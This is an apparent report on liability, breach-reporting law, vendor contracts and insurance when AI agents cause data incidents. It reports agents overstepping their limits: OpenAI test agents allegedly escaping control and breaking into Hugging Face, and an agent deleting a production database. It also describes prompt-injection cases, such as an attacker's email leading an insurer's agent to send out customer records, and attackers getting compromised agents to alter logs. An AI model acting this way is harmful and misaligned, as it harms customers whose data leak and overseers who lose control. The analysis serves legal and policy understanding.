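California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, but the state will publish anonymised summaries.

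New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires a company to report incidents merely because it uses a frontier model. Even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents would be hard to fit into California's definition of a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt. It might qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

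### Four cases under the rules

The table applies the rules to four cases. Its answers assume that the companies have customers in both the EU and the United States.

| Case | Report to a regulator? | Tell the people affected? | Public disclosure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposed to staff for two hours | Only if it poses a risk to people or meets a sector's threshold | Only if the risk is high | Usually not |
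| Deleted database restored from backup | Only if the outage posed a risk or disrupted a covered service | Only if the risk is high | Usually not |
| Patched vulnerability, no known victim | No | No | No |
| The insurer's 5,000 records | Yes | Probably | Only if the insurer is listed and the breach is material, though some states publish notices |

The exposure at Meta resembles the first case. Unauthorised access by employees is a personal data breach under the GDPR, but the company doesn't have to notify anyone if harm to people is unlikely. It could reasonably conclude this if access logs show that only a few trusted employees opened the files and that nobody copied them, but not if the files contained medical records or private messages. In the United States, the exception for good-faith access would probably cover engineers who came across the data in their work, but not an engineer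 who looked up a former partner.

If a company loses a database and later restores it, the period when the data were missing still counts as a breach of availability. Students are unlikely to suffer harm that requires notification if a course platform loses their homework for a day. A hospital that must cancel surgery is much more likely to have to notify. A bank also has to check DORA, under which more than two hours of downtime in a critical service counts towards the threshold for a major incident. If the backup is a week old, the company has permanently lost a week of data and must assess that loss separately.

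EchoLeak is an example of the third case. Microsoft's customers had nothing to report if nobody had used the flaw against them, because a vulnerability is not itself a breach. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that vulnerabilities like this one also fall outside Article 73 unless they cause the kinds of harm it covers. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but this requirement would not cover a flaw known only from research. Microsoft published its advisory anyway. If a customer later discovered that someone had stolen data through the flaw, that customer's 72 hours would start then.

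The insurer has the most reporting to do. Suppose an employee notices the 5,000 records at 9 a.m. on a Monday. If the insurer classifies the incident as major at noon, the first DORA report is due by 4 p.m. that day. The GDPR notification is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, or on Friday if the Digital Omnibus becomes law as proposed. If the insurer is listed in the United States and decides on Wednesday that the breach is material, it must file with the SEC by the following Tuesday, assuming no public holiday. It would also have 30 days to write to California residents whose records contain the kinds of data covered by that state's law.

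The GDPR requires the insurer's letter to customers to describe the breach and its likely consequences clearly. Calling it "an email error" would not be enough, because that would suggest the records got out by accident when a thief has them. The insurer could instead write that "an attacker tricked our automated email system into sending your file", which would tell customers what they need to know to protect themselves without naming the agent, the platform or the model.

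In most circumstances, companies can therefore lawfully keep the first three cases unpublished. The insurer can do the same if it isn't a listed company, although its breach may soon become public because 5,000 customers know about it. A breach's absence from the public record is not by itself evidence that the company broke the law.

### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

Under the GDPR, the insurer must describe the type of breach, roughly how many people and records it involved, its likely consequences and the measures taken. These details help protect customers but would not help another company secure its own agent.

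Pustozerova and colleagues propose a much more detailed report, which follows the agent's steps up to the incident. For the insurer, it would include:

- the malicious email, the rest of the model's context, and its messages and reasoning
- every record the agent read or changed, and where outside data came from
- the tools the agent could use, and the exact requests it made and answers it received
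- the login behind each action, and the person or program that started the task
- how much the agent could do without approval, and how much it actually did

The last item matters because a company may formally require approval while its employees click "approve" without reading. The report would then show that a person had a chance to stop the agent. If the agent works with other agents, the report should also include their messages and permissions, because the failure may come from how the agents interact.

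This list would have helped with several of the disputes described earlier. A record of each request and approval could have shown whether an Amazon engineer approved the deletion itself or only the general task. But Pustozerova and colleagues have not tested the list on real incidents, and they leave open which items should be mandatory. They also warn that a long form could create so much administrative work that it causes failures.

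Much of this information disappears unless the company saves it at the time. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool requests or changes to an agent's memory. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants instructions in that memory gradually.

A full report can cause another breach. A search by the insurer's agent returned 5,000 customer records, so a complete copy of the agent's tool results would contain all of them. The proposed list also includes the authentication tokens the agent used, which could let a reader log in if the insurer had not revoked them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose.

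Attackers could also exploit the reporting system. They might design an attack that leaves no trace in the fields a report covers, or get a compromised agent to alter its logs. They might even attack a company mainly because the law would force it to reveal confidential information afterwards. If companies use agents to write or analyse the reports, attackers could try to manipulate those agents.

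Publishing only totals does not fully solve the problem. Suppose an authority publishes the average number of stolen records once ten companies have reported. A competitor files nine false reports of 500 records each, and the authority publishes an average of 950. The competitor can then calculate the number in the one real report:

$$10 \times 950 - 9 \times 500 = 5{,}000.$$

Checking who files each report would make this harder. Pustozerova and colleagues also suggest replacing free text with broad categories that each contain enough reports to hide individual companies. A category as broad as "AI system error" would protect the insurer, but nobody could learn from it. A description as specific as "email injection at an insurer, 5,000 records" might identify the insurer. The authority could give the vendor the full details and publish only the category.

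### Do breach laws work?

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, is the best-known evidence on the effect of these laws. US states adopted them at different times, so the study compared changes in reported identity theft in states with and without one. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. People who are notified of a breach can watch their accounts, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to notify anyone.

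The effect is modest, and the data came from consumers' complaints to the FTC. Many victims never complain, and those who do often can't tell how a thief got their data. In *More Than a Suspect* (2020), Bisogni and Asghari studied a longer period with a different statistical method and also found only a slight reduction. They concluded that security specialists learn more when attorneys general publish the notices.

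We can learn little from either study about an agent that deletes a database, since nobody can use deleted data to steal an identity. Any benefit from reporting such a deletion would come from companies taking more care or learning from one another, which is harder to measure than identity theft.

Lin and She suspect that some companies report false discovery dates, so a shorter deadline may produce some reports that only appear prompt. When an AI agent causes the breach, tamper-resistant logs would make this lie riskier, because a regulator could check when someone first opened the relevant records.

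A duty to report breaches caused by agents also can't help when companies miss a breach or don't recognise the agent's role, as with 800 of the 1,000 breaches in the earlier invented example. Requiring companies to keep usable logs might lead to more reports than a larger fine for not reporting.

### Confidential reporting

Aviation has long encouraged people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The EU combines mandatory and voluntary reports under Regulation 376/2014. Pustozerova and colleagues cite this regulation as proof that the law can require people to report mistakes without punishing them, and suggest a similar approach for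 serious incidents under the AI Act.

A reporting scheme for AI agent incidents could record the malicious text, the agent's tool requests in order and which control failed, then warn other companies without naming the one that reported. Companies would have less reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity than they do with a public filing. The scheme could also cover near misses, such as the altered Amazon Q extension that failed to run because of a syntax error.

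US law already gives some protection to companies that share security information. Mascellino reports that CISA can protect information in voluntary reports from disclosure. Another law gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress in November 2026 to renew this law for ten years. But the law is a poor fit for incidents that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting files.

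The most serious objection to confidential reporting is that it protects companies but harms their customers. Companies should therefore file confidential reports in addition to sending letters to customers. SIFMA and the banking associations prefer to give operational details to regulators in confidence, which is reasonable for details that would help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to keep investors from learning that a material breach happened.

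Reporting is also easier in aviation than in business software, because pilots share the danger with their passengers and airlines can't hide a crash. A manager who gave an agent too much access may have nothing to fear except the consequences of reporting the breach. Protecting managers from punishment when they report would address that fear, but it could also shelter those who ignored repeated warnings. The EU's aviation rules exclude gross negligence from protection, and a reporting scheme for AI agents would need a similar limit. Regulators would then have to decide whether letting an agent email strangers without approval was an ordinary mistake or gross negligence.

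Companies would also have to trust that their reports stay confidential. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property has contributed to underreporting. Pilots trust NASA with their reports, and a company might likewise trust an independent body more than a regulator that can fine it. That body would still have to pass the technical details to the platform vendor, which may have its own reasons for keeping them secret.

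## How the choice of vendor divides liability

In the earlier example, the insurer spent $1 million on letters, lawyers and fraud monitoring after its agent emailed 5,000 customer records to a stranger. Suppose compensation, a fine and lost business bring the total to $6 million. The insurer built neither the language model nor the platform, so it will want the companies that did to pay a share. Those companies' standard contracts leave most of the loss with the insurer, even if a flaw in their product caused the breach.

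### The chain from model provider to customer

The model provider sells to the platform vendor, which sells to the insurer. The insurer may also hire an integrator, a consultancy that connects the agent to the mail system and customer files and sets its permissions. The insurer's customers usually have a contract only with the insurer.

Each company's main duties are to whoever pays it. The model provider has to secure its own servers and deliver the service it documented. The insurer is owed a product that matches its description by the platform vendor, and competent work by the integrator. The insurer has to take care of its customers' records. A customer whose record leaks will therefore normally claim against the insurer, which can try to recover the money from the vendor or the integrator. The vendor can in turn claim against the model provider. Each of these contracts may contain a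 liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other.

A cap generally binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the insurer's customers can also try to sue companies higher up the chain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes such a case, though it did not involve an agent. Hackers obtained the names, email addresses and locations of thousands of OpenAI users, and one user sued both OpenAI and its analytics supplier, Mixpanel.

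Some failures involve products from two vendors. For example, many companies use Anthropic's models through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. In an older version of its terms for these customers, Anthropic states that it "is not responsible for Bedrock". If a leak results from the way the model and the platform work together, each vendor can blame the other's product, and the customer has to prove which one failed.

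### Controllers and processors

The GDPR divides responsibility for personal data between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. The AEPD regards an AI agent as a means of processing data, so a company remains the controller when it hands a task to an agent. In the example, the insurer is the controller, the platform vendor is its processor and the model provider is a sub-processor. If the insurer used OpenAI's models directly, OpenAI would be the processor under the data processing addendum that OpenAI (2025) attaches to its business contracts.

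The roles are less clear when an agent uses other services during a task. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the controller has to document where the data go, which third parties receive them and each one's role. For example, a search engine that keeps the agent's queries for its own purposes may be a controller too.

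Regulators usually turn to the controller first, because it chose the agent and has to notify them of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that they can fine a controller for what a processor did on its behalf. The main exception is when the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably have agreed to. In another case that month, the court ruled that a controller sued after a hack has to prove that its security was appropriate.

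The insurer would find that difficult. The AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", under which a system should never combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action, and the insurer's agent combined all three. Ignoring the recommendation does not automatically violate the GDPR, but a customer's lawyer would certainly mention it.

Customers can claim compensation from a processor only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If the controller and the processor both bear some responsibility, a customer can recover the full amount from either one, and the company that paid can then claim the other's share.

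It is unclear whether a model that follows instructions in an attacker's email has departed from the controller's instructions. The insurer never told the agent to send records to strangers. But OpenAI's addendum counts the customer's settings as instructions, and the insurer had set up the agent to read outside email, look up records and send replies. OpenAI could argue that it only processed the text the insurer's program submitted.

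### What the vendors' contracts provide

The table compares OpenAI's services agreement and related terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a specified kind of claim.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and fees owed | Indemnities |
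| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded, with exceptions that include a breach of OpenAI's security duties | Excluded, along with lost data |
| Vendor's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity covers | Claims about its applications, its content or its misuse of the service | Claims about its inputs or its misuse of the service |
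| Security duty | Follow OpenAI's stated security measures | Protect customer content with at least reasonable care |
| Notice of a personal data breach | Without undue delay | In a separate data processing addendum |
| Responsibility for an agent's actions | Customer | Customer, for all activity under its account |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |

The OpenAI column relies partly on the May 2025 version of the agreement, which OpenAI has since replaced. The main limits seem unchanged. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the January 2026 version, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) gives the same twelve-month cap, though only in a machine-written summary. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

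OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain the clearest statement about agents. The customer decides what access and authority to give its agents and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share". It must also set limits and review what the agents do, to a degree that suits the task, even if it bought them to save staff time. The AEPD lists a similar problem, shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision, among the threats from agents.

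Other vendors rely on terms about "output" that seem to be written for people who read a model's answer before using it. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, disclaims liability for any consequences of the customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output". Anthropic's terms likewise make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, which they define as responses generated from inputs. A model's request to delete a database is presumably one such response, but many agents carry out such requests before anyone can review them.

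When data leak, the indemnities mostly protect the vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic would defend the insurer if a newspaper claimed that a model had copied its articles, but not if customers sued over stolen records. The insurer's own promises are broader. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's service has to cover claims related to that application, and the cap does not apply. If the insurer had built its agent that way and its customers won $1 million from OpenAI, it might have to reimburse OpenAI for the full amount. Anthropic's agreement would require the insurer to cover claims related to its inputs, which would include the records the agent looked up. This is somewhat fairer, because the insurer does not have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the contract.

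OpenAI's duty to report breaches would also be of little help to the insurer. OpenAI has to notify a customer after it becomes aware of a breach, but it may have no way of noticing this one, because no intruder entered its systems and the records left through the insurer's own mail server. For the same reason, OpenAI probably did not break its security duties.

Customers have even less protection if they use features still in testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services under the 2025 agreement and does not apply the same security measures to them. It also takes no responsibility for data that an agent has passed to another company's application. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for third-party features.

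There are decent arguments for capping model providers' liability at a low amount. The deployer decides which data to connect to an agent. The provider can't see how valuable those data are, and it charges the same price whether the customer connects a lunch menu or 5,000 medical files. In Wang and colleagues' replications, the situation mattered far more than the model, which supports this view.

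The arguments are weaker for a finished agent, because the platform vendor designs much of the setup the agent runs in. Replit's users did not choose to have development and production share a database. Only Replit could change that default, and a vendor that pays little for its customers' losses has less reason to make such a change before something goes wrong.

### How much of the loss the insurer can recover

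Let $L$ be the insurer's loss, $R$ the part for which it can prove that the vendor is liable, and $C$ the cap. The insurer then bears

$$L - \min(R, C).$$

Suppose that the insurer pays the platform vendor $400,000 a year and that the cap is one year's fees. Even if the insurer could prove that the vendor was liable for everything, it would bear

$$\$6{,}000{,}000 - \$400{,}000 = \$5{,}600{,}000,$$

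or 93% of the loss. Some customers negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. With a cap of three times the annual fees, the vendor would pay at most $1.2 million and the insurer would bear $4.8 million. The cap would have to be 15 years' fees to cover the whole loss.

The insurer would recover less in practice, because it first has to show that the vendor broke the contract. Suppose it has an even chance of winning and would spend $150,000 on the arbitration, which it can't get back. With the one-year cap, its expected gain is

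$$0.5 \times \$400{,}000 - \$150{,}000 = \$50{,}000.$$

A company might reasonably decide that this is not worth a year of arguing with a vendor it still depends on.

The cap also depends little on how much damage an agent can do. If the insurer had built the agent itself and paid a model provider $30,000 a year for usage, it could recover at most $30,000, or 0.5% of the loss, even though the agent could open the same customer files. The cap also falls as models get cheaper.

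A cap on a vendor's liability may not hold if the vendor behaved badly enough. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law allows, which for customers outside Europe means Californian law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. An ordinary weakness in a vendor's product would not normally count as wilful injury.

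### Buying, building or running an agent

A company can buy a finished agent, build one on a model provider's interface, or run an open-weight model, which its maker lets others download and use on their own computers.

| Choice | Control | Evidence after a breach | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agent | Limited to the settings the vendor offers | Mostly in the vendor's logs | Against the platform vendor, up to the cap |
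| Agent built on a provider's interface | Company designs the tools, permissions and approvals | Company can log every prompt and tool request | Against the model provider, usually only for failures of its service |
| Open-weight model | Company also controls the model and its updates | Company can keep everything, including the exact model | Usually none against the model's maker |

The buyer of a finished agent has the best case for blaming the vendor, since the vendor designed the program that surrounds the model. But the buyer may have trouble proving that case without the vendor's records. OpenAI's addendum allows a customer one audit a year, at the customer's expense, and OpenAI may offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. Those reports describe OpenAI's security in general and wouldn't explain why an agent sent a particular email. The best time to ask for detailed logs, and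 for a promise to preserve them after an incident, is before signing the contract.

A company that builds its own agent can enforce narrow permissions outside the model. If it doesn't, it can hardly blame the model provider. If an integrator made the mistake, the integrator's contract matters as much as the provider's. A contract that promises only "a working claims assistant" would make it hard to show that the integrator had agreed to set narrow permissions.

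With an open-weight model, the data can stay inside the company, and the model's maker is neither a controller nor a processor. The company can also rerun a failed task on exactly the same model, which would help in a dispute about the cause. But it has to detect attacks and install improvements without a provider's help. Common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence, exclude warranties and nearly all liability. A company can regain some recourse by buying support from a hosting firm or an integrator, though that firm's liability would probably also be capped.

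The difference in recourse can matter less than the difference in expected loss. In the example, buying a finished agent gives the insurer a claim worth at most $400,000. If the company could cut the expected loss from $6 million to $5 million by building its own agent with narrower permissions, it would save $1 million, more than twice the maximum claim. A small company without security engineers might well make the loss more likely by building its own agent, and should probably buy one.

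### Claims outside the contract

A company can't avoid responsibility to its customers by arguing that its software is a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline's rules did not allow that. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

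*Moffatt* is often cited in discussions of agents, but it is a weak precedent for them. The tribunal handles minor claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot gave false information but took no action, and nobody asked whether its supplier should pay. Still, it is hard to see why a company should be responsible for its software's advice but not for an email it sent.

Injured people may also have claims against a vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software had screened his applications to many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The judge was applying employment law and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Injured people could try a similar argument against a vendor whose product takes over the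 work of a claims department, though data protection law may not have an equivalent rule.

The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) makes it easier to sue the makers of software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was negligent. If the maker defies a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A maker can't avoid liability by contract, or by pointing out that an attacker exploited the defect. Component makers, which could include the model provider, can also be liable.

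However, the directive would do little for the insurer or its customers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. Neither a leak of personal details nor a purely financial loss is enough by itself. A customer might therefore have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but the insurer would have none if the agent deleted its customer database.

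A company that builds an agent for its own use can count as the manufacturer, so building one may add a liability that buying one would not. Open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for that product's defects.

The most prominent US case about agents concerns a developer's tests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

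In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing the models were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

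Bonta's argument resembles the reasoning in *Moffatt* that a company is responsible for a system it chose to run, however independently the system acts. But the suit would not settle who pays when a customer's agent leaks data, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, Hugging Face had not agreed to cap OpenAI's liability, and the state is seeking penalties and changes in conduct, not damages for a victim. The case could still help deployers if it brings out documents showing what OpenAI knew about its models' behaviour. A customer could use them to argue gross negligence, which would remove the cap on OpenAI's liability.

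### What insurance covers

The insurer in the example can buy insurance too. Here "underwriter" means the company that sells it that cover.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many US underwriters, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and certain other harms such as defamation. They often already exclude lost data and data breaches, so the new forms change fairly little for a company whose agent leaks records. The underwriter W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, which applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. If customers or shareholders sued the insurer over the 5,000 records, an exclusion like that could leave it to pay for its own defence.

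Cyber policies are more useful, but many were written with intruders in mind. They typically pay after a "security failure", such as unauthorised access. If an agent emailed out records using valid credentials, an insurer could dispute whether a security failure had occurred. Since 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition has offered wording that expressly includes security failures caused by AI. An agent's own mistake, such as deleting a database during maintenance, may require separate cover for system failures.

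A few firms sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced one that pays for certain losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. These policies usually require an assessment of the system first, which may benefit a company even if it never makes a claim. It is too early to judge how readily underwriters pay, since they seldom publish individual claims.

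Insurance does not get around the vendor's liability cap. After paying out, the underwriter can normally take over the company's claim against the vendor, but the cap still applies. If a cyber policy pays $3 million and the vendor's liability is capped at $400,000, the underwriter still bears $2.6 million. The company also has to notify its underwriter promptly, and may lose its cover if it hides a breach.

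### What courts have yet to decide

No court seems to have ruled on who pays when prompt injection turns a company's own agent against it. Several questions would matter in such a case:

- Has a processor departed from the controller's instructions if its model follows an attacker's text?
- Is an agent defective because an injection succeeded, when every leading model is vulnerable to some extent?
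- Is it negligent to sell an agent that can read strangers' email and send data out without approval, or only to use one that way?
- How should a court divide the loss between a deployer that granted broad permissions and a vendor that made them the default?

A vendor accused of selling a defective agent can argue that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. The claimant can answer that the vendor could have required approval before the agent sent email, as Salesforce did after PipeLeak. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because a product can be unsafe even if one of its components can't be made perfect.

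Disputes between deployers and vendors may not do much to clarify who is liable, because both OpenAI and Anthropic require arbitration, which is normally private and sets no precedent. The insurer's customers have signed no such agreement with the vendor, so the first public rulings are more likely to come from their lawsuits.

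## How the choice of vendor affects reputation and disclosure

Contracts may leave the insurer with most of the loss, but they don't determine whom its customers blame. Applied to agents, the old business saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM would mean that a company whose agent leaks data looks less careless if it bought the agent from Microsoft or Salesforce than if it built the agent itself.

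This claim has three premises. A popular vendor looks like a prudent choice because many competent companies chose it too. If its product fails, the attention is spread across all the affected customers. News stories lead with the vendor's name, so readers remember the vendor and forget which companies used it.

A popular product may also attract more attackers, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach would cost the insurer $2 million in lost goodwill if it had built the agent, but only $1 million if a well-known vendor had. If the yearly chance of a breach is 1% for the insurer's own agent and 3% for the vendor's, the expected yearly cost is $20,000 with its own agent and $30,000 with the vendor's. But a large vendor's better security could just as well make a breach less likely.

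### Whom people blame

Nobody seems to have tested whether customers are more forgiving when a leaking agent came from a well-known vendor. The closest evidence is a service-robot experiment, *Users taking the blame*, which compared how people assigned responsibility after a robot succeeded, failed, or failed and then recovered. The average rating of the firm's responsibility was 4.61 after a success and 5.66 after a failure. The average rating of the robot's responsibility rose only from 4.63 to 5.03, which could be due to chance.

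If people judge AI agents in the same way, the insurer's customers will mostly blame the insurer. But the ratings covered only the robot and the firm, not the manufacturer, so they can't show whether people would have partly blamed a famous manufacturer. A robot that fails in front of a customer is also quite different from a leak that the customer reads about in a letter.

The share price results described earlier don't help either, because they don't compare breaches at a supplier with breaches in a company's own systems. Syracuse University's *Cyber Failures and IT Capability Reputation* (2025), which summarises research by Michel Benaroch, recommends that a company acknowledge to investors the weakness a breach has revealed and promise to fix it. A company that blames only its vendor acknowledges no weakness of its own that it could promise to fix, though it could still promise to restrict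 what the vendor's product can access.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, hundreds of companies could blame the same vendor for a series of thefts involving Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had bought the company behind Drift the year before, according to the news site The Record.

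Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password. Anyone who steals the token can get the same access.

Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept code. The attacker downloaded material, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They later got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. From about 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from those customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. Google's advisory on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the attacker mainly wanted credentials.

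Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, published a detailed account of its own breach. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out what it held. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

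CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft initially said the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised.

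This was a breach of an AI product, but there is no sign that an agent's action caused it. The attacker took the tokens from storage and sent requests directly to Salesforce, so the attack did not require Drift's language model to process a malicious message or call a tool. A chat widget without AI would have exposed the same data if its vendor had stored the same tokens. Salesloft said that no weakness in Drift caused the thefts, according to SecurityWeek, but this is true only in a narrow sense because the tokens came from Drift's own cloud environment.

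### How the affected companies described the thefts

The affected companies had to explain to their own customers why an attacker had their data. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) opens with Salesloft's announcement that someone had breached Drift, and says in the next sentence that the attack affected "hundreds of organizations, including Palo Alto Networks". Tenable, another security company, wrote that it was "among the many organizations impacted". Both statements are accurate, and both name the vendor and mention the other victims, as one would expect if the companies hoped to share the blame.

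Cloudflare also mentioned the hundreds of other victims, but added, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". It apologised and wrote that companies need to limit what such tools can access. Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce* quotes a commentator who called the disclosure "an excellent example of transparency and accountability". One commentator's praise is little evidence of whether customers trusted Cloudflare more, but the admission did not bring only criticism.

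News coverage only partly supports the idea that the vendor's name leads the story. Drift or Salesforce appeared in most headlines, but well-known victims often came first, as in The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* and CRN's *Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk Impacted In Third-Party Salesforce Breach*. These companies made headlines even though there were hundreds of other victims. A regional insurer would probably have escaped notice, though partly because few journalists would have heard of it.

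The vendors' reputations also suffered. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Drift's name "totally tainted" and expected Salesloft to rename the product, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users, complained that people were associating Salesforce with words like "hack" and "breach" although its core platform had no flaw. A famous vendor can attract more blame than it deserves, but this may not reduce the blame its customers get.

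By September 2025, only 22 companies had confirmed that the Drift thefts affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). If all 700 potentially affected organisations had lost data, the public would have known of

$$\frac{22}{700} \approx 3\%$$

of them by name. The other 97% did not necessarily hide anything. Some may have lost no data, and others may have written to their customers without publishing a statement. The companies that did go public were also unusual. CRN's article lists ten cybersecurity vendors among them, and customers of such companies probably expect more openness than customers of a furniture chain.

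Depending on the method, researchers could count the Drift thefts as one breach, 23 or more than 700. A company that uses a popular vendor can therefore easily be missing from breach statistics, even if it has told everyone it should. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) recommends counting a breach at a supplier as a series of events, one at the supplier and one at each affected client.

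### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had no vendor to share the blame with when thieves took about $6.3 billion from it on 29 October 2026. On 3 November it published an investigation report describing an attack in several stages.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). "Vibe coding" means describing software to an AI model and letting it write the code. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with.

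In September, someone posing as a project director offered an engineer a job at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

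Landymore's headline overstates the role of vibe coding in the theft. The June download gave the attackers useful information, but the malware they relied on later came from the fake job interview. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps required an AI model.

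Neither Constantin nor Segal explains whether the tool was an agent that chose some of the steps or a program the attackers used to send commands. The theft might also have succeeded without the tool, because intruders who controlled an engineer's computer may have had another way to reach the other two machines. Until someone publishes what the tool did, the case is best described as an attack that used the victim's own AI tool.

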